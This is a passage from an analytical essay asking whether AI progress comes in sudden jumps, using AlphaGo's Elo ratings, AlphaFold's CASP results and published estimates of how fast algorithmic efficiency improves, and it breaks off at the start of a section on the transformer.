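In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none in their formal match. They also played five faster informal games, and Fan Hui won two. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without extra stones, but a program can cross that threshold without a jump in strength. A tournament that Silver and colleagues held between Go programs gives a better measure of any jump. Crazy Stone, the strongest of the older programs, was rated 1,929. The tournament also included versions of AlphaGo with some parts removed, all running on one machine with eight GPUs.

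| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Value network and search only | 1,655 |
| Policy network with no search | 1,517 |
| Rollouts and search only | 1,457 |

No single part explains AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone, and how much each part contributes depends on the order in which they are added. With rollouts alone, AlphaGo was much weaker than Crazy Stone, which had better hand-written rules for its simulated games. Adding the policy network raised AlphaGo's rating to 2,416, or 487 points above Crazy Stone, and then adding the value network raised it another 474. In this order, about half of the lead came from combining a move predictor, an idea with close precedents, with a known type of search. The other half came from the value network, which is the best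 candidate for a single new insight. If the value network is added first, AlphaGo is only 148 points above Crazy Stone, and the policy network adds the remaining 813.

More hardware raised the rating further. AlphaGo reached 3,140 with 176 GPUs spread over many machines, but only 2,181 with a single GPU. Converting these leads into years of earlier progress, at one stone a year, requires knowing how many Elo points a stone is worth. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank with about 230 points. In their tournament, however, starting with four extra stones was worth only about 600 points to Crazy Stone, or 150 a stone. The last column gives the range between these two conversions.

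| AlphaGo's hardware | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 176 GPUs | 3,140 | 1,211 | 5 to 8 |
| 8 GPUs | 2,890 | 961 | 4 to 6 |
| 1 GPU | 2,181 | 252 | 1 to 2 |

The single-GPU version of AlphaGo probably makes the method look worse than it was. It had two seconds a move instead of five, and forty parallel searches had to share one GPU. Adding a second GPU raised its Elo rating by 557 points, whereas going from 8 GPUs to 176 added only 250.

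Grace's estimate of 100 points per doubling of computation can also be used to correct for hardware. To gain 961 points, Crazy Stone would have needed nearly ten doublings, or around 800 times as much computation, and probably more because the returns diminish. Crazy Stone used 32 ordinary processors and no GPUs. If AlphaGo's eight GPUs let it do 32 times as many operations, those five doublings would explain about 500 points. The method would account for the other 460 or so, a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 25 times.

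The earlier trend also has to be corrected for hardware. If half of the yearly gain came from better hardware, methods alone had been adding only half a stone a year. At that rate, 460 points equals four to six years of progress, and the single-GPU lead equals two to three years. AlphaGo with 176 GPUs was therefore five to eight years ahead of the public trend before any correction, and its method alone was perhaps two to six years ahead. Removing the extra hardware shrinks the jump much less than one might expect, because it also removes hardware's share of the earlier progress.

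This correction covers only the hardware AlphaGo used while playing. The comparison with Crazy Stone omits the computation used to train the networks, which took 50 GPUs about four weeks in all, and the additional computation for the self-play games.

### A leap, or a steep climb with more money?

Many people who knew the field saw AlphaGo as a leap. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) quotes Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, who called the victory over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed such a win was at least a decade away. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one in March 2016. DeepMind later rated the version that played Lee almost 600 points above the one that had beaten Fan Hui five months earlier.

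Brundage was more sceptical. He argued that Crazy Stone and the version of AlphaGo with 176 GPUs were two different states of the art, one for small teams with modest hardware and the other for a large team with a lot of it. He thought AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of schedule, but the old trend had never included an effort on this scale. Grace's survey supports the point about effort, since individuals, pairs and university groups had written most of the earlier programs, whereas the AlphaGo paper has twenty authors. Brundage added that breakthroughs would surprise people less if somebody regularly forecast what more staff, data and hardware could achieve.

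AlphaGo was a jump, even though the sceptical reading is right about its causes: tree search was nine years old, move-predicting networks had already appeared, and a large company had decided to pay for the work. Someone in early 2015 who knew all the components and extended the ratings would still have predicted AlphaGo's strength several years too late. Adding the value network raised AlphaGo's rating by 474 points, equal to two to three years of earlier progress. Greater spending explains little of that gain, since the versions with and without the network ran on the same machine, although DeepMind needed the means to play 30 million games as well as the idea.

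Progress remained faster afterwards. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui has a rating of 3,144. AlphaGo Master, which won sixty games in a row against top professionals online around the start of 2017, had a rating of 4,858 on the same scale, and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, reached 5,185. AlphaGo therefore gained about 1,000 points a year for two years, four to seven times the earlier rate. These ratings come largely from games between programs and may exaggerate the differences a human opponent would notice. Even so, AlphaGo's record looks like a jump followed by faster progress, as AlexNet's does.

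### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, starting from random moves and playing only against itself. It used a single neural network to choose moves and judge positions, and needed no rollouts. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs), while the earlier version had used 48.

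Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had long expected sudden jumps in AI, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view. He argued that DeepMind had made the program stronger by using a simple design and discarding centuries of human Go knowledge, and had built it without trading components with other companies. The economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to advance through many small contributions, replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool but doubted that it was close to the last one that human-level AI would require.

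DeepMind's own comparisons weaken the claim that giving up human knowledge caused the leap. Master used nearly the same algorithm as Zero but was first trained on human games, and it was more than 1,100 points stronger than the version that beat Lee. Zero added only 327 points, with a larger network and forty days of training. Much of the improvement came from two changes to the network design of a system that already worked. Replacing the older convolutional design with a residual network, a type borrowed from image recognition that had won the ImageNet contest in 2015, added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

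AlphaGo Zero ran on modest hardware during play, but training it took a very large amount of computation. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018) reports OpenAI's estimate that it used 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet. The simplicity that impressed Yudkowsky depended on an amount of self-play that few groups could then run. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu 2019) describes later improvements to the training process and the network that together cut the required computation about fiftyfold. Wu's program, KataGo, overtook a leading open reproduction of DeepMind's method after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, whereas the reproduction had needed thousands of GPUs for two weeks.

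## Was AlphaFold a sudden jump in protein structure prediction?

In 2018, DeepMind entered AlphaFold in a protein structure prediction contest and won. In 2020, a redesigned system, AlphaFold 2, won by a far larger margin. The contest had already been running for more than twenty years, so progress before AlphaFold is much better documented than progress before AlexNet.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, or residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists want to know the shape because it helps explain what the protein does, but measuring it in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 100,000 unique proteins had a measured structure, while databases held the residue sequences of billions. Researchers had been trying to predict the shape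 from the sequence for more than fifty years.

### How the contest works

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has taken place every two years since 1994. Its organisers find proteins whose structures laboratories have just measured, or will soon measure, and have not made public. They release only the proteins' sequences. Entrants usually have three weeks to submit predicted structures, which independent assessors compare with the measured ones. Some target proteins resemble a protein of known structure, which a program can use as a template. The hardest targets, called free-modelling targets, resemble no protein of known structure.

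The main score is the global distance test (GDT). *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) defines it as the average of four percentages, which are the shares of residues that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions when a computer lays the predicted shape over the measured one. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) A prediction with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its residues within those distances scores 70. Random predictions score about 20, and a score of about 50 usually means that the overall fold is right. Above 90, the remaining differences are about as large as the errors in the laboratory measurements.

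| Contest | Year | Best group's score on the hardest targets |
|---|---|---|
| CASP7 to CASP10 | 2006–2012 | Roughly flat |
| CASP11 | 2014 | Slightly higher |
| CASP12 | 2016 | About 40 |
| CASP13 | 2018 | 58.9 (AlphaFold) |
| CASP14 | 2020 | 87 (AlphaFold 2) |
| CASP15 | 2022 | No separate score; slightly higher over all targets |

The three numbers are medians from *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021). The description of the earlier years comes from *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) by Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had entered his own program that year. By 2022 the hardest targets no longer had a separate ranking, because AlphaFold 2 had done almost as well on them as on the easy ones (Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues, 2023, *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*).

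### The first AlphaFold joined a climb already under way

AlQuraishi compared AlphaFold's 2018 gain with the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016, and found it was about 1.8 times as large. The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, gained almost exactly the average. More than half of AlphaFold's gain was therefore in line with the existing trend, and the rest put it 0.8 of a contest, or about 19 months, ahead. AlQuraishi called the result an "anomalous leap", but warned that his measure depends on very few contests and that the difficulty of the targets varies. He also noted that the gain from 2014 to 2016 had been about as large in absolute terms and had made few if any headlines.

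That climb began with evolutionary covariation. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other. Researchers line up the sequences of related proteins (a multiple sequence alignment) and look for positions that have changed together, which are probably close to each other in space. Attempts in the 1990s failed because the statistical models were too simple, but better models appeared from about 2011. They predicted contacts, meaning pairs of residues within about 8 ångströms of each other, and other software then searched for a shape with those contacts. The new models made little difference in 2014 because most of the hardest targets had too few known relatives, but their value became clear in 2016.

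By then some groups were also using deep networks. Jinbo Xu's group applied a residual network, a design from image recognition, to the whole table of covariation signals at once, so that evidence about one pair of residues could inform the prediction for another. According to CASP, the average precision of the best contact predictor rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. Twenty-six methods in 2016 beat the best method of 2014, so more than one laboratory had improved.

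A few weeks before the 2018 results, Xu published a preprint on predicting distances between residues instead of contacts. DeepMind had apparently reached the same idea independently and took it further. AlphaFold's network gave a probability for every range of distances between each pair of residues. Xu's method kept only the most likely range, whereas AlphaFold used all the probabilities to build a smooth function that was lowest when the protein's shape best fitted the predictions. It then adjusted the shape step by step to lower that function's value. DeepMind had begun with a more complicated folding procedure and discovered only halfway through the contest that this simple one was enough.

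AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from such ideas and half from careful engineering of the network. He also thought that combining Xu's predicted distances with Zhang's more sophisticated folding software might have rivalled AlphaFold. Xu's and Zhang's groups had been competing and had kept their methods to themselves.

### AlphaFold 2 was much further ahead

On the hardest targets, the median score rose by about 19 points in 2018 and by another 28 in 2020. If 19 points equal 1.8 contests of progress at the 2012–2016 rate, then 28 points equal 2.7. The two systems therefore made about 4.5 contests' worth of progress in two contests, which put AlphaFold 2 roughly five years ahead of the earlier trend. The conversion is rough because AlQuraishi's measure uses average scores and these are medians.

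A forecaster who expected the 2018 gain to repeat would have been less surprised by AlphaFold 2. Another gain of 19 points would have brought the score to 78 in 2020, and the actual 87 is only about one year ahead of that. But this forecast extends a line through two points, the second of which was itself a surprise. The relative size of the two jumps also depends on the scale. AlphaFold removed about a third of the gap between the previous best score and 100, close to the share of remaining errors that AlexNet removed, while AlphaFold 2 removed about two thirds. On a logarithmic scale of error, AlphaFold 2's jump was three times as large as AlphaFold's.

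AlQuraishi's forecasts provide a check that doesn't depend on fitting a curve. In 2018 he expected the median score over all targets to be between 70 and 90 by 2022, and did not expect most targets to exceed 90 until the late 2020s. AlphaFold 2's median was 92.4. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he wrote that he had expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, and that the next best group was about on course for this. AlphaFold 2 reached 1.6 ångströms, which he had not expected before the end of the decade.

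The other entrants' results show roughly where the field would have been without AlphaFold 2, although those entrants had the benefit of DeepMind's 2018 ideas. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' overview of the 2020 contest, reports that other groups had by then overtaken the first AlphaFold. Those groups were still far behind AlphaFold 2. On a measure that ignores the worst-fitting 5% of residues, AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms and the next best group's was 2.8. AlphaFold 2 produced the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, whereas the first AlphaFold had done so for a third of the targets in 2018.

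### What AlphaFold 2 changed

Earlier programs condensed the alignment into statistics about pairs of residues before passing it to the neural network. AlphaFold 2 gives the network the aligned sequences themselves. The network keeps two tables, one for the sequences and one covering every pair of residues, and passes them through 48 blocks of a design DeepMind named the Evoformer. Each block updates both tables using attention, a mechanism that learns which parts of the input should influence which others, and passes information from the sequences to the pairs and back. Evidence from covariation that two residues are close can therefore change how the network processes the sequences.

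If residue A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. Some of the Evoformer's updates therefore use triangles of residues to revise its information about each pair, which helps the network arrive at distances that all fit a single shape.

Another network, the structure module, turns the result into three-dimensional coordinates. It treats each residue as a rigid piece with its own position and orientation, starts all the pieces at the same point, and moves them into place over several rounds. Because one continuous calculation leads from the sequences to the coordinates, training can adjust every part of the system to reduce the error in the final shape. The first AlphaFold's network learned only to predict distances, and a separate procedure then had to find a structure that fit them. AlphaFold 2 also feeds its output back through the whole network three times, which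 Jumper and colleagues call recycling.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 partly on the model's own predictions. It used an already trained version to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences and kept the high-confidence predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and measured structures, with three predicted examples for every measured one.

Several of these ideas had precedents. AlQuraishi and a group led by John Ingraham had each built a single trainable system that predicted coordinates from sequence information, but both systems used less evolutionary information and neither could match the leading methods. Self-training and attention came from other areas of machine learning. But no program before AlphaFold 2 in 2020 had combined these ideas to reach anything close to its accuracy.

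### One insight or many?

Jumper and colleagues retrained the system without particular components and concluded that a variety of mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), AlQuraishi reviewed these results and was shocked at how little the structure module's celebrated attention mechanism, which works directly with positions in space, seemed to matter. Removing it hardly changed the accuracy as long as recycling remained. By his reading, removing recycling alone also did little harm, though a commenter thought the chart showed a larger loss. Removing both reduced accuracy considerably.

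A small loss from removing one component doesn't show that the component was unimportant, because another may serve the same function. DeepMind's results showed this when it removed sources of sequence data. The average score fell by 0.4 points without one large database and by 0.7 without another, but by 6.1 without both. Even so, the ablations don't support the idea that a single discovery produced the jump. AlQuraishi judged that the system contained the equivalent of "six or seven solid ML papers".

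Computing power does not explain the jump either. DeepMind trained the network on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips for about eleven days. This is about 1,400 processor-days, nearly the same as for AlphaGo's networks in 2015, though on much faster chips. The whole effort took several times more computing power, since the contest entry used five trained models and the self-training required an earlier one. AlQuraishi considered this a lot by academic standards but unsurprising for the problem. DeepMind also used a lot of computing power for the contest predictions, running much of the network repeatedly for each protein. It later found it could drop most of these repetitions, making the system eight times faster with almost no loss of accuracy.

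Estimating the compute-equivalent gain would require running the 2018 design with the 2020 computing budget. Without that test, it remains uncertain how much of the improvement came from the method. AlQuraishi had expected to find brute-force computing in the paper, but he was more impressed by the software engineering that had made it unnecessary. Computing power probably mattered more during development because, as he had pointed out in 2018, a team with plenty of it can test and discard ideas quickly.

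### How strong is the case for a jump?

AlphaFold 2 is the clearest jump so far in this history. The trend before it covers many contests, unlike the trend before AlexNet, and independent assessors scored every entry in a contest on the same unseen proteins. The organisers judged the 2020 targets harder than those of the previous few contests, so easy targets don't explain the result. Rivals with access to the same public data finished far behind. The result also overturned the organisers' assumption that atomic accuracy would require simulating the physics. That assumption had led them to add a category for refining predictions in 2008, but none of the refined models in 2020 were nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2's direct predictions.

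One objection is that the field was small and underfunded, so a rich newcomer could easily overtake it. AlQuraishi put the number of academic researchers in the low hundreds, in dozens of groups, and complained that drug companies had invested virtually nothing. But the academic effort was still larger than the one computer Go had attracted, and DeepMind's 2018 team had only about ten researchers. The objection also fits 2018 better than 2020, because DeepMind had already entered the field when AlphaFold 2 appeared. Its team had grown by then, though, and its 2020 contest abstract listed 18 joint first authors.

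A better reason for caution is that groups typically kept their methods private until each contest ended, so two years of progress became visible at once. Meanwhile, DeepMind could combine its ideas internally as they appeared. AlQuraishi suggested that if the same research had taken ten years instead of four, several laboratories would probably have published the ideas one by one, and the record would have shown gradual progress. AlphaFold 2 was still a leap in what anyone could do, even though this makes it less of a leap in understanding. AlQuraishi estimated that academic groups would have needed at least five or six years to reach the same point by themselves. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (2021) reports that a university group came close within months of DeepMind describing its approach.

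The limits of the GDT score make progress after AlphaFold 2 harder to measure than the jump itself. Laboratory errors make a GDT of 100 very unlikely, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues had expected a practical limit of about 90. A ceiling can only hide progress above it, and the threefold gap in ångströms confirms that AlphaFold 2's lead was not an artefact of the score. But the ceiling prevents anyone from telling whether the rate of progress also changed. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025) reports a small improvement on single proteins in 2022 and almost none in 2024, probably because little room remained. Predictions for groups of proteins bound together had more room to improve, and methods that extended AlphaFold 2 nearly doubled the score for predicted contacts between proteins from 2020 to 2022.

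Growth in public data cannot account for most of the 28-point gap between the first AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, because the two systems had much the same data to learn from. AlphaFold 2 could not have learned without the Protein Data Bank, where laboratories deposit measured structures, and which had taken decades to reach about 175,000 entries. But DeepMind trained the system only on structures released by the end of April 2018, before the first AlphaFold's results were known, and most of its sequence data also dated from 2018 or earlier.

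AlphaFold's advance still seems to have depended on the accumulated data. RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, also folds into complicated shapes, but the Protein Data Bank contains far fewer RNA structures. In 2024 the best deep-learning methods predicted RNA structures no better than traditional methods did, and both did very poorly when no similar structure was available. The organisers think the most likely reason is the shortage of training data.

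## How fast do algorithms improve, and could the estimates detect a jump?

Nobody has measured AlphaFold 2's gain in units of compute. For image classifiers and language models, though, researchers can compare many systems to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given result has fallen. They usually report a constant rate, such as threefold per year, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that many forecasts of AI assume equally smooth gains in future. Whether a constant rate is evidence that past gains were smooth depends on how researchers estimated it.

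### Following the cheapest model at a fixed score

The more direct method starts with a fixed score on some benchmark. A researcher lists the AI models that reach it, in order of release, and keeps each one that used less training compute than all the earlier ones. A line fitted to the logarithm of their compute over time shows how fast the compute needed for that score has fallen. Hernandez and Brown used a version of this method in 2020. They took AlexNet's accuracy as the fixed score, re-implemented 15 popular image classifiers, and found that the compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months.

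The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the accuracy chosen as the target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated it at several levels of accuracy on ImageNet, counting only a program's first guess. The compute needed to reach 60% accuracy, close to AlexNet's level, halved every 7.7 months. The halving time was 5.4 months at 84% and 0.67 months at 88%, about the best any system had managed without additional training data. Taken literally, the last figure means that methods improved about 250,000-fold in a year. Progress looks much faster at harder targets because older methods can reach an easy target with a little extra compute but might never reach a hard one with any realistic amount.

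*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) applied the method to language models released between 2023 and 2025, using an average of ten benchmarks as the score. The compute needed to score at least 45 fell about 30,000-fold a year. For a score of at least 50, it fell only twofold a year, but that estimate is based on just two models. Across all the score levels, the weighted average was 57-fold a year and the median was 16-fold.

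### Fitting a formula to the whole record

The alternative is to fit a formula to every model with usable data, including those that set no record. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gathered results for about 230 language models and began with a scaling law that treats a model's size and its training data separately. They then let both count for more as the years pass. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is

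L = E + A / (N·eᵍᵗ)^α + B / (D·eʰᵗ)^β

L is the loss, E the irreducible loss, N the model's size, D the amount of training text, and t the number of years since a reference date. A, B, α and β are constants. If g and h were zero, this would be an ordinary scaling law, and loss would fall only with a larger model or more text. If they are positive, a model of fixed size trained on a fixed amount of text does better every year, as though its size had grown by a factor of eᵍ and its data by a factor of eʰ. The researchers choose the values of all these constants that best fit the record.

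Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so better methods raise effective compute at the combined rate g + h. For example, if they doubled effective size every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the formula. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier fitted a similar formula to 124 image classifiers and found a halving time of 9 months.

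Developers improved their methods and raised their compute during the same years, so the two effects are hard to separate. Two later studies therefore began by measuring the effect of compute alone, comparing small and large models that one company had trained with the same recipe. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) did this for METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In the two model families it examined, doubling the compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37%. The time horizons of leading models had been doubling every 7 months, and compute would have had to grow about 14-fold a year to produce that growth alone. It grew about fourfold a year, so better methods had to account for the remaining factor of about 3.5.

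Ho, Denain and colleagues used the same approach with their combined scale of 38 benchmarks and estimated that algorithms improved about sixfold a year. The estimate depended heavily on which family of Meta models they used to measure the effect of compute. The original LLaMA models gave fivefold a year, LLaMA 2 gave fourfold, and LLaMA 3.1 gave twentyfold.

### The estimates side by side

The table converts each result to the factor by which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls each year. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals unless marked otherwise.

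| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Yearly factor | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Fixed score | 1.7 | – | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image classifiers from 2012 | Formula | 2.5 | 1.4 to 10 | 9 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | Formula | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 | 8.4 months |
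| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon, 2019–2025 | Formula | 3.5 | 2 to 37 | 7 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | Formula | 6 | 1 to 50 (across model families) | 5 months |
| Scher, 2025 | Ten benchmarks combined, 2023–2025 | Fixed score | 16 to 57; overall view 20 | 2 to 200 (80%, judgement) | 2 to 3 months |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | All training of language models | Judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) | 4 months |

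The estimates from 2020 to 2024 are now out of date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues counted only improvements in pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The 2025 estimates include some of the gains from later stages, such as training a model to reason.

Scher's figures are also high because they measure catch-up, or how quickly developers can match an existing result with less compute. Developers who are catching up know the result is possible and can often train on the stronger model's output. Progress at the frontier, where nobody has an example to copy, may be slower. A sudden lead would have to appear at the frontier, so the catch-up rate is a poor guide to whether one has occurred.

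Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the first author of two of the studies in the table, gave tenfold a year as his best guess in 2026, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. This uncertainty also affects how many years of progress a jump represents. A method with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 equals about two years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year, one year at tenfold, and about seven months at fiftyfold.

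The best-known number in this literature, a 22,000-fold gain, is extrapolated from the rate of improvement that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8 months, it falls by a factor of 2.83 each year, and a 22,000-fold gain takes about 14.4 halvings, or 9.6 years. Gundlach and colleagues, among others, give the period as 2012 to 2023, but eleven years at this rate would bring 16.5 halvings and a gain of about 93,000-fold. The original paper counts from 2014, the date of its earliest model with known training compute, to 2023, which is much closer to 9.6 years. Its data contain no directly observed gain of even 10,000-fold.

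### How a fitted rate hides steps

In the formula for language models, g and h are constants. Fitting it can show that progress was fast or slow, but not that it was uneven. Suppose that a field has only two good ideas in nine years. Each cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 16, and nothing else improves. Efficiency relative to the first year is then

1, 1, 1, 16, 16, 16, 256, 256, 256

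The best-fitting exponential curve through these nine points rises 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months, and accounts for 90% of the variation in the logarithm of efficiency. Yet all the progress came from two ideas, each of which brought more than three years of it at once. The good fit that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues obtained is therefore no evidence against jumps. Their formula explained about 91% of the variation in results held back for testing, but much of that came from differences in the models' size and data.

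Erdil and Besiroglu warn against reading their constant rate of improvement as a finding. They would have preferred to estimate efficiency separately for each year, which could have revealed jumps. But most of their classifiers dated from the later years, and the yearly estimates would have been too noisy to use.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues ran a limited check for a change of pace. They allowed the rate of progress to change once, at the start of a chosen year, and repeated this for each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was somewhat faster after the cutoff in every case, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, the year the transformer appeared. They did not consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and they warned that their data were too limited to rule out a weaker one. Because the check was designed to find a change in the rate, it could have missed a sudden jump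 in the level in any of those years.

The confidence interval is so wide that a fit like this could not detect a single tenfold improvement within a decade. Over ten years, a halving time of 14.3 months, at one end of the interval, produces a gain of about 340-fold, whereas 4.5 months, at the other end, produces a gain of about 100-million-fold. When Epoch AI later recalculated the interval with updated data, it widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

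### Differences between laboratories

The formula also treats everyone who trains a model at the same time as having equally good methods. Anson Ho now calls this assumption "clearly false". Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how it can distort the estimated rate. Developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work, perhaps in smaller experiments, so the scale of a training run may be correlated with the quality of its methods.

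The distortion could make the estimated rate of algorithmic progress too low or too high. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the gains from their methods to data, and the estimate is too low. But a developer with better methods may be able to lead without much data, while weaker rivals use more to compensate. Data then appears less useful than it is, and the estimate is too high because the fit attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

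Whitfill's evidence for the second possibility comes from β, the exponent that describes how much extra data helps. Experiments that held methods constant put it at about 0.37, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues obtained about 0.04 from the historical record. The record shows most directly how fast loss falls with time, which depends on the product of β and h. Dividing by β gives h, so if β is nine times too small, h is nine times too large. Applying a ninefold correction to the whole headline estimate would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to six years and reduce the yearly improvement to about 12%.

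Such a large correction is hard to accept on this evidence. Whitfill calls it a first-pass estimate and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Other approaches also point to gains of several times a year. Epoch AI, for example, compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that used the same training compute and scored far higher on a broad test of knowledge. The improvement was equivalent to a gain of two to five times a year.

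Even a moderate correlation between the quality of a developer's methods and the amount of data can distort the estimated rate of progress. Whitfill simulated records with a known rate of progress, using the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. When the true rate was 45% a year, the fit returned 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of –0.5. These numbers depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume. Measuring the effect of compute within a family of models avoids much of the problem, because all the models in a family share the same methods, but so far those estimates are based on very few families.

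Combining data from different laboratories also blurs the timing of any jump. If one laboratory adopts a powerful method immediately and others follow over the next two years, average efficiency rises gradually even though each laboratory improved suddenly. Fitting an exponential to the combined data would then smooth the rise further.

### False jumps

Tracking the least training compute used to reach a fixed score doesn't require assuming that progress is smooth, but it can show jumps that never happened. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If methods had improved fivefold in that month, the same pace would multiply efficiency by 5¹², or about 240 million, over a year. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score band as xAI's Grok 3 about a week later, with far less compute.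 A better explanation for both gaps is that xAI used more compute than the best available methods required.

At a rate of 2.83-fold a year, a fivefold difference equals about a year and a half of algorithmic progress, but two competing companies can differ by that much in the same month. Comparing two models therefore cannot show that a new method caused a jump unless the models were otherwise trained the same way.

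Most leading developers do not publish their training compute, and errors in outside estimates do not cancel out. An underestimate makes a model look unusually efficient and can set the trend, whereas an overestimate usually drops out because the method keeps only the models that used the least compute. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates as high as 200-fold a year, partly because the compute figures for a couple of models were wrong. Scher also had no good compute estimate for OpenAI's o1, which probably reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, and plausibly with less compute. The analysis therefore measured later models against Grok 3's high compute, which may have made their improvement look larger.

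A commenter on Scher's analysis argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both widely seen as using compute inefficiently, accounted for the whole result. When Scher repeated the calculation without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter accepted the correction but still thought that a method with such widely varying results was unreliable. That criticism seems right for individual score levels, though the median is harder to dismiss. The two made similar forecasts for the following year, with Scher expecting the compute needed for one particular score to fall twentyfold and the commenter expecting about thirteenfold.

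Distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one, can also look like an algorithmic leap. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT with 3% of its compute. That implies a gain of more than thirtyfold if one ignores the compute used to train BERT. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate, although companies often do not disclose which models are distilled. Including them lowered the estimate from sixfold to fivefold. Scher included them, reasoning that developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. That makes sense for estimating how quickly others can catch up, but less sense for detecting a jump at the frontier, because the gain depends on a larger model that somebody had to train first.

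### Searching for a change of pace

Ho, Denain and colleagues tested whether their combined benchmark scale could reveal a sudden acceleration. They simulated data in which capability began to grow twice as fast, then fitted two connected straight lines to estimate when the slope changed. With moderate noise, the procedure detected the acceleration within two to three months. But in simulations with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

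In the real record, the procedure found a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 after it, which is 1.95 times as fast and just short of the twofold increase the researchers required. The procedure produces so many false alarms that this would be weak evidence by itself. But METR's time horizons show a similar change in 2024, when the doubling time may have fallen from 7 months to 4. The two records share many models, so they are not fully independent, but their agreement makes a real acceleration more likely.

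That acceleration was a change in the slope of overall capability, which reflects compute as well as methods. Finding a jump in the level of methods alone requires experiments that measure the compute-equivalent gain of individual innovations. Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments on several major innovations in language modelling and concluded that algorithmic progress looked "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest", with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. The gain from a single innovation can also grow with compute, so steady yearly improvement need not mean that researchers are making discoveries steadily.

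## Did the transformer produce a jump, and when?

Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in June 2017. They built it for machine translation, and that year it scored only modestly better than earlier systems. Later experiments suggest that its advantage grew as developers used more compute, so the size of the jump depends on when one measures it.

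### Attention before the transformer

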